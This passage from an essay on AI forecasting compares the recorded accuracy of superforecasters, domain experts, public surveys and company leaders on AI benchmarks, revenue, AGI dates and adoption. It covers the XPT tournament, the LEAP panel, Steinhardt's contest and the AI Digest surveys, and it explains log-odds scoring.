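The best evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from a tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency serving the American intelligence services. Sarma and colleagues cite it as proof that scoring forecasts can identify people and methods that do much better than a simple baseline. Most superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of that tournament. The rest qualified later through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that superforecasters kept their lead across several years of geopolitical questions.

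Those questions mostly concerned the near future. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied the superforecasters, had found in an earlier project that both specialists and generalists were less accurate about more distant events. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), that project had no data on whether forecasting is futile beyond three to five years. A few of its side exercises covered longer periods, but the longest won't resolve until 2097.

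Tournaments depend on feedback, and long-range questions provide almost none. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) therefore argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival such as engineered pandemics or uncontrolled AI. Organizers can't wait until 2100 to award prizes, and near-term events that reliably indicate what will happen by then are hard to find.

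### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid this problem with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or other risks. According to the call for entrants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the questions would cover the next three years, the next ten, and 30 or more years ahead.

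Participants first forecast alone, then joined online teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts. The organizers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate, after which everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Most participants spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

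Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, says forecasters could earn two kinds of reward besides the usual payment for accuracy. They could win prizes for good written explanations, and on questions about years after 2030 they were rewarded through reciprocal scoring. Under this method, each forecaster gave her own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. For example, she might give an AI catastrophe a 5% chance but predict that the typical superforecaster would give it 2%. The organizers could check the 2% within months, and she earned more the closer it was to the typical superforecaster's actual answer.

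Reciprocal scoring relies on the hope that people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting the world. Some evidence supports this for short-range questions, but nobody has been able to test it over decades. In the XPT, superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, so their advantage may be weak evidence of how well they understand the future.

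Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that AI experts and superforecasters did little to change each other's views in four months of debate, although the organizers had expected them to converge. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little danger of being proved wrong.

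Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave more mundane reasons. One said a single forecast had taken about 90 minutes, and teammates often took over a week to reply, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate for such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls.

The experts were also an unusual group. According to figures quoted in the same discussion, 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The XPT experts were people who knew a field and were willing to spend months debating existential risks, so they may not resemble the thousands of researchers surveyed in ESPAI.

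### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four on AI. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (problems from school mathematics contests), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (a reading comprehension test on long passages). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

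| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress on all four, the superforecasters by more each time. The Olympiad was the biggest surprise. The experts' median forecast for a gold medal was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, but gold came less than three years after the tournament closed. Willison notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that systems from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 points out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth.

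Forecasters who could keep updating came much closer. In March 2025 the median on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) was December 2025, and the middle half of the forecast ran from June 2025 to September 2026. The question was harder in one respect, because it required a publicly available model and the winning systems in July 2025 were not public. Only 21 people had forecast, and they had seen more than two years of progress that the XPT participants hadn't, because the XPT froze its forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

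Yet across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Treat the four AI results as yes-or-no forecasts and use the Brier formula. The superforecasters' squared errors add up to 3.28 and the experts' to 2.33. That is a large difference over four questions, but spread over 38 it changes the average by only 0.025. (This is a rough guide to scale, since many of the questions asked for a number rather than a probability.)

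The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts predicted faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. A tie overall therefore doesn't mean the two groups were equally good at forecasting AI.

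### Why simple rules beat individuals

Participants easily outscored a sample of educated members of the public, who did about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But the typical participant scored worse than two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

Many of the questions suited simple forecasting rules. Some were about rare events that didn't occur, such as attacks with unusual weapons. A rule that gives such an event no chance gets a perfect score each time it doesn't happen, while a careful person who says 5% gets a small penalty. The rule would get the largest possible penalty if one of the events did occur, so its score over a few years without one overstates its accuracy. Other questions were about quantities that change slowly and steadily, where a forecaster who expects a turning point usually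 scores worse than one who extends the trend in a straight line.

This is weaker evidence about AI than it sounds, because the Forecasting Research Institute reports how the rules did across the whole set of questions, most of which are not about AI. The assumption of no change must have failed on the AI benchmarks, since scores rose a lot. Someone extending a trend in Olympiad results in 2022 would have had very little data to work from.

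Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the top sixth. For example, if five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100 and guess 60, 85, 95, 120 and 200, they are off by 36 on average, but the median guess is off by only 5. This is because the high and low errors cancel, and the guess of 200 affects the median no more than a guess of 120 would have.

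The median forecast seems to have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, though the evidence is weak, and it was no more accurate than extrapolating the trend. Taking the median could not have corrected the AI forecasts, because most people erred in the same direction. The median forecast date for the Olympiad was too late in both groups.

### How LEAP works

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute launched in June 2025, is closer to a survey, with no teams or debate. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people who work on AI policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, so the institute can compare the groups.

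Each monthly survey, or wave, has a theme. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the survey on AI in science and medicine, which was open from August 18 to September 15, 2025. Replies came from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts who replied made up about four-fifths of the expert panel, far above the 15% who took part in the 2023 ESPAI, though the panelists had already agreed to join. The fourth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered AI research and development, technology companies' value and hiring, and the building of huge data centers.

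For most quantities, panelists give three numbers: a middle estimate, one they think has a 25% chance of being too high, and one they think has a 25% chance of being too low. They also explain their reasoning. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the average explanation was 92 words long. Where no public measure exists, the institute may use the panel's own later votes to settle a question, which caused the dispute over the 2030 scenarios.

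Because panelists give ranges, Murphy and colleagues could separate each expert's uncertainty from disagreement between experts, which the ESPAI curves combine. Uncertainty within each expert's forecast accounts for 49% of the variation, and differences between experts account for 51%. Profession explains very little of the variation, as economists, computer scientists, company staff and policy researchers gave much the same forecasts as groups.

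### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP is new, and most of its questions are about 2030 or 2040. But AI has already passed several levels that forecasters expected it to reach later. The table combines the institute's figures with those of Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and compared its forecasts and his own with the results in October 2026.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
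| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at a yearly rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

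FrontierMath is a set of original problems that could each take a mathematics PhD student several days. The median member of the public expected AI to solve 50% of them by 2030, while 23% of experts expected at least 90%. AI reached 90% four years before 2030. Todd was more optimistic than most panelists, forecasting 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

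Some of the later rise may be due to a change in the test. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, released a revision that corrected errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so forecasters in 2025 had reason to expect scores to level off well below 100%. But the revision can't explain the 40% score at the end of 2025, which was already higher than Todd's forecast for a year later.

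LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on hard problems from programming contests. Todd's forecast of 23% was well above the average forecast of experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI scored more than twice that a year before the date he was forecasting for. He attributes part of his error to thinking about benchmark scores in the wrong way. When scores are low, a jump from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 10% two years after the first score, while doubling every six months gives 32%. Doubling has to stop before scores reach 100%, so it only works early on. Todd had also been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he chose a forecast between the old trend and the new one.

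The work forecast is a less clear miss. The institute had told panelists that AI assisted 2% of American work hours in late 2024, but a revised version of the research behind that number implies about 4.1%, with a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. Panelists who forecast 4% for a year later therefore expected the share to double. If the 5.7% is comparable with the revised figure, the share grew by only about 40%. The forecasts were too low because they started from too low a figure, and the panelists may have overestimated growth.

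Superforecasters' revenue forecasts were too low by at least $10 billion with five months to go. Todd's median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies is the only one of his forecasts that he thinks may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. So forecasters were wrong mainly about what AI can do and how much customers pay for it, rather than about its effects on the whole economy.

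The median expert also expected that by 2030 driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips and AI would use 7% of the country's electricity. If these or other 2030 forecasts are too high, nobody will know for years, so an early tally like this one can't include them.

### The time horizon forecasts

In the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, participants forecast the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. When the wave opened, the best model could complete software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd had forecast 6 hours by the end of the year and thought in October that this was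 on track.

The panel predicted that progress in 2026 would continue at its historical pace rather than slow down. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April 20 and the end of December means doubling about every seven months, which matches the historical rate Sarma and colleagues cite. Forecasters who extended the trend from the last published figure forecast too low because the next model far exceeded that figure, and METR had added the model's result to its chart before the survey closed.

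Their forecasts for later years are harder to understand. Asked when AI would manage tasks of eight hours or more at the same success rate, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. But if task length doubled every seven months from the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, it would reach eight hours by the fall of 2027. The experts' two medians are therefore consistent only if progress slows sharply after 2026. They may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but developments during three weeks of the survey were a reason to expect the opposite.

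The superforecasters gave the earlier date here, although in the XPT they had been the more cautious group on every AI question with a known answer. In LEAP's first three waves, they still tended to expect slightly less progress than the experts.

### Dates for AGI

The eighth wave also included a question about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that can outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. Assuming that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that such a system exists, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047. The experts gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier.

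In 2022 the order was reversed. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. The two tournaments defined the milestone differently and only nine AI experts answered in 2022, so the experts' apparent move from 2046 to 2050 isn't evidence that their views changed. The superforecasters' move of 13 years is more likely to be real, though the difference in definitions could also explain it.

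LEAP provides better evidence that forecasters changed their minds, because the same people answered one question twice. In the first and eighth waves, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, "technology of the decade", electricity at level 8, and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much over the nine months, closing half of the gap between the groups. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their original answer.

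### Short-range accuracy and long-range views

The institute checked whether the XPT participants who forecast the next three years best also agreed about 2100, which would be a reason to trust them. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

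The result shows that skilled forecasters were spread across the range of opinion, so their skill doesn't help in choosing between the opinions. It doesn't show that short-range skill is useless over long periods. The test was also weak, because few of the 38 questions had anything to do with AI, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may have little bearing on skill at judging whether AI will be dangerous.

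People who disagree about the long run often agree about the short run. The tournament's organizers found surprisingly high agreement on 45 nearer-term indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI. Karger and colleagues likewise found that the people most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near one. When both groups make the same near-term forecasts, the results can't show which group is right. Much of their disagreement is about what a very capable AI would do, which can't be settled by benchmark scores.

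Short-term accuracy may be a better guide to long-term forecasts of dates than of risks, because someone who underestimates AI progress over three years may well be underestimating it over 20. In the XPT, the AI experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on all four AI questions and expected advanced AI 14 years sooner. This is only a weak reason to prefer the experts' date, because it rests on a single comparison between two groups whose ranges mostly overlap (2029 to 2100 for the experts and 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters). The institute's near-zero correlations aren't evidence either way, since they concern levels of risk, not dates.

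Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. They also recommend looking for early indicators that predict later progress. The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he hasn't, the forecasts will score 0.0001 and 0.0081, a difference too small to tell the groups apart. Both groups will have been badly wrong if he has, with scores of 0.98 and 0.83.

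## Forecasts of benchmark scores one year ahead

The XPT and LEAP each included a few benchmark questions among many others. Two other projects focused on near-term measures, mainly benchmark scores, and checked the forecasts after a year.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, which the XPT later used too. Of the other two, one tested how well systems recognized actions in videos, and the other tested how well they recognized images altered to fool them. Forecasters gave a full probability distribution for each score.

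| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the ranges had been sound and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. But the results weren't independent, because a better language model tends to raise both the MATH and MMLU scores, so the two misses are weaker evidence against the ranges than the 5% figure implies. The size of the MATH error is harder to excuse, because the forecasters had expected 52% in June 2025 and AI came within two points of that three years early.

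The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a Google model that appeared on June 30, the day of the deadline. The best score before Minerva was 7%, according to Steinhardt (2023) in *AI forecasting two years in*. If Google had waited until July 1, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Small prizes, averaging about $20 per question, might explain the poor forecasts. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

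### The second round

Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse, but few had recorded any forecasts. In July 2022 he and his research group spent an hour forecasting benchmark scores for June 2023, and he published the reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*.

The group forecast the MATH score in several ways. Scores had been rising by 2.9 points a month, which would give 85% after another year. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so the group assumed 60% of the old pace and got 71%. It also got 71% by considering known ways to improve on Minerva, such as better methods of choosing among its answers. Steinhardt allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress, then raised his median to 73% because he had underestimated progress before and the Metaculus median was 74%.

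| Forecast made in summer 2022 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Result on June 30, 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that their median was too low, because just combining the strengths of two existing models would give about 74%. He later ranked Metaculus slightly ahead of himself, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. The rankings of the two XPT groups are shaky because the XPT had asked about 2024, so Steinhardt compared its forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus instead of with results. He was also ranking his own forecasts, and the comparison covered only two scores.

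Still, he became more optimistic about experts. He had based his low opinion of them on hallway conversations, and he thinks people do better when they have to commit to numbers with a little money at stake. Some may also have inside information. A participant in both Hypermind and the XPT commented that he skipped the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

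### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran a broader exercise from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part. Most of them came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a typical group. Epoch AI, which helped analyze the results, found that 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than the ESPAI researchers did, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would turn out extremely badly.

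The forecasters predicted the best scores at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath and four other benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended problems in machine learning engineering, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs in Python software, Cybench of tasks from hacking competitions, and OSWorld of simple tasks on a desktop computer. The forecasters also predicted the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

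| Measure | Starting figure given | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The combined forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, mostly by chance. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December, while the survey was still open, and reported a score of about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median afterward was about 10 points too high. Pooling the two groups gave a number between these medians, close to the actual score. The later group may also have started from too high a figure, since the best score Epoch AI got from o3 in its own tests was 18.7%.

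Two of the other results are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

The revenue forecast was the worst. It started from OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, which was out of date; a better figure for the end of that year is about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the better starting figure. The old figure therefore explains less than half of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained the actual figure, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

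People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Their accuracy score averaged −0.014 across the five benchmarks, where higher is better, and the later group's averaged +0.059, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The later group might have done much worse if they doubted HLMI because they thought AI was improving slowly. But someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think HLMI is decades off because they believe benchmarks leave out most of what it requires.

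### Why percentage points mislead

A rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial, and a rise from 50% to 67% looks like a breakthrough. On another reasonable scale they are the same size. Take the odds of a score p, which are the number of problems solved for each one failed, and then the logarithm:

log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Adding the same amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by the same factor. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) doubles them. A model that scores 2% solves 2 problems for every 98 it fails, and doubling the odds makes that 4 for every 98, or 3.9%. At 50% the model solves one problem for each failure, and doubling the odds makes that two for each failure, or 67%. Doubling the odds at 90% raises the score only to about 95%.

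If a score starts at 2% and its odds double nine times, it rises to about 4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 57, 72, 84 and then 91%. A forecaster who saw the first rise and added two points each time would predict 20% at the end. Todd treats the rises from 2% to 4% and from 10% to 20% as equal, and they are nearly equal in log-odds, at 0.71 and 0.81.

Scores don't have to follow this curve, but they often roughly do, probably because a typical benchmark has many problems of medium difficulty and fewer very easy or very hard ones, so a steadily improving model gets through the middle quickly. The curve also assumes that a score of 100% is possible, but between 5% and 10% of the SWE-bench Verified problems are probably faulty. All the models Epoch AI had tested had solved only 87% of the problems between them, so the median forecast of 88% for a single model was very ambitious.

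Measuring errors in log-odds also changes which forecasts look good. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was 7 points too high and the OSWorld forecast nearly 13 points too low, but both had the odds wrong by a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8. On Cybench, respondents expected the odds to triple from a starting score of 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured a score of 45% with OpenAI's o1. Tripling the odds from 45% gives 71%, which removes almost half of the 20-point error.

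Even when scores are converted to odds, Steinhardt's first forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH. Their forecast implied that the odds of a correct answer would roughly double from 2021, when the score was 6.9%, but the odds rose almost fourteenfold.

### Forecasts for 2026

The 2026 edition of the survey closed on January 25, 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Its benchmark questions resolve at the end of December, so nobody can fully score them yet. One is about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number.

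Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, published her forecasts in January on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast was that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169. By April, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave about a 73% chance that it would reach at least 170. Cotra also expected the longest time horizon, at a 50% success rate, to rise from 4 hours and 49 minutes to 24 hours by December. Within about two months, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, on the same blog, that her software forecasts were much too conservative.

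Her median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December was $110 billion, with an 80% chance of at least $60 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had already reached $100 billion by July, so her median will probably be too low again.

She listed five tasks that she thought AI would probably manage by the end of 2026 and five that it probably wouldn't, and was about 80% sure of each. The first list included solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems got perfect scores in July. The second list included writing, from scratch, a mathematics or theoretical computer science paper good enough for a top journal or conference. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September looks like a counterexample, although mathematicians directed the agents. The second list also included creating an original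 text adventure with ten hours of first-rate play, which AI had not managed by August.

### Scores and usefulness

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become more impressive as fast as people who expect AGI soon predict, but more useful only as fast as people who expect it later predict. A good reason to expect this is that benchmarks need problems a computer can mark, and AI companies can train their models on similar problems. RE-Bench tasks give quick, clear feedback, whereas a researcher at an AI company has to work with millions of lines of code and keep several projects going at once. A model could do very well on RE-Bench and still be unable to do that researcher's job.

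Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* partly supports him. It describes 2026 demonstrations in which AI completed software tasks that would take people months or years. These tasks are far bigger than ordinary benchmark problems, so the progress isn't confined to tests. But their results are also easy to check, unlike those of much office work.

Revenue is the best evidence against Patel. If usefulness lagged behind scores, people who forecast the scores about right should have overestimated what customers would pay. The survey respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, despite being unusually optimistic about AI. Cotra's revenue forecast of $17 billion was also far too low, even though most of her benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high. Revenue also grows when more people hear about a product or a company spends more on selling it, but nearly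 fivefold growth in a year is hard to explain if the products were improving only on tests. Patel seems to be wrong about how quickly people would find AI worth paying for, though he may be right about replacing whole jobs.

Benchmark forecasts are less clearly useful for dating the next major advance. The AI Futures Project notes that the respondents' median date for HLMI was 2030 and that their benchmark forecasts were about right, which "would naively indicate" that AI is on track for 2030. But respondents with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the same argument would support their dates equally.

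A better argument for the benchmarks is that they would give some warning if AI were about to speed up AI research, which would bring further advances sooner. Four of the five involve coding or computer use, skills that AI would need for that research. But Cotra expected large gains on benchmarks in 2026 and gave only a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year.

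The forecasters predicted sudden advances poorly. Samotsvety and the Hypermind forecasters did not foresee Minerva's jump on MATH, and most of the early AI Digest respondents did not foresee o3's jump on FrontierMath. Steinhardt made his good MATH forecast weeks after Minerva's release, when he could study how the model worked and list what remained to improve.

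## Forecasts by company leaders

The forecasters who missed the jumps on MATH and FrontierMath were mostly outsiders. The heads of AI companies see new models months before the public does, which should help them forecast, but they also sell AI. They tend to make forecasts in interviews and blog posts, giving a date but no probability and no agreed way to tell whether the event happened.

Some of these forecasts are about capability (what AI can do), and others are about adoption (how much people use it and what changes as a result). The most famous ones do not separate the two.

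### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked part-time at Google, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

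The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, according to *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) from AI Forecast Ledger, a website that tracks prominent predictions. The Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016 (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). Radiologists' average salary in 2025 was $571,000, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

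Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was about capability, and it was partly right. In 2020, researchers at Google described in *Nature* a program that read screening mammograms better than six radiologists. The advice assumed that hospitals would then need fewer radiologists, which doesn't follow. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis, and cheaper readings may lead doctors to order more scans. American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped training them in 2016, as Hinton advised, no new ones would have qualified after about 2021, and today's shortage would be worse.

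Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he thinks he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. That is a much weaker claim than the original. Even the ten years he allowed have now passed, and hospitals still rely on radiologists to read scans.

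### Musk on driverless cars and superhuman AI

In April 2019, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors, "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year." He expected more than a million of them on the road. Tesla gave its first paid robotaxi rides in June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in the passenger seat. This limited service began 74 months after his forecast, which had implied a wait of at most 20 months.

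In October 2020 Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix. Musk was therefore roughly right about when a car could drive passengers around a city by itself, but badly wrong about how soon Tesla could do it and how fast such cars would spread.

In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". At the end of 2025 AI could win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad but still failed at many things most people find easy. By early 2026 he was predicting the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), an anonymous blog post that accuses him of pushing his AGI date back by a year every January. Someone who predicts AGI for the next year every year will eventually be right, but that won't show they could predict the date. Musk may well declare success this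 time, since AI has now solved problems that no mathematician could, but there is no agreed test for being smarter than any human, and AI is still worse than people at much physical work.

### Amodei on code

On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing essentially all of it. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) soon dropped the "may" in a caption, which said he had predicted that AI would write all code within a year.

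Seven months later, Amodei told Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its customers. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he answered "on many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes even this narrower claim, estimating that AI was writing about half of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into shared code, and 90% on only a minority of teams. The overall share might be close to 90% if it included scripts that people ran once and threw away, but few people would take Amodei to have meant that.

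Redwood Research guessed that AI would write 90% of Anthropic's code by some point between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to 15 months after the forecast. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) called the prediction largely true of Anthropic but put AI's share of code at 20% to 40% in most other businesses. Two months later, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged that AI was probably generating at least 90% of all new lines of code. Its writer had saved the prediction a year earlier, expecting to laugh at it. Both estimates could be right, because a few heavy users of AI can produce most of the world's new code while people still write most of the code at a typical business.

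This is also why the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much work it has taken over. If a programmer writes as many lines as before and AI adds nine times as many that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share is 90% even though it has taken over none of the programmer's work. Redwood Research guessed that a 90% share at Anthropic would less than double how much its engineers got done. A commenter who thought the company had high standards for shared code would have been surprised by anything less than a fourfold increase.

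Redwood Research also estimated the size of Amodei's error. It interpreted his words as roughly a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, which leaves 35% for what actually happened. The post's author had expected the forecast to fail and estimated that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, which means he would have given the actual outcome a little over twice the probability, or just over 70%. Amodei's error was moderate for a single forecast, and it bothered the author less than Amodei's failure to admit it.

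### Agents at work

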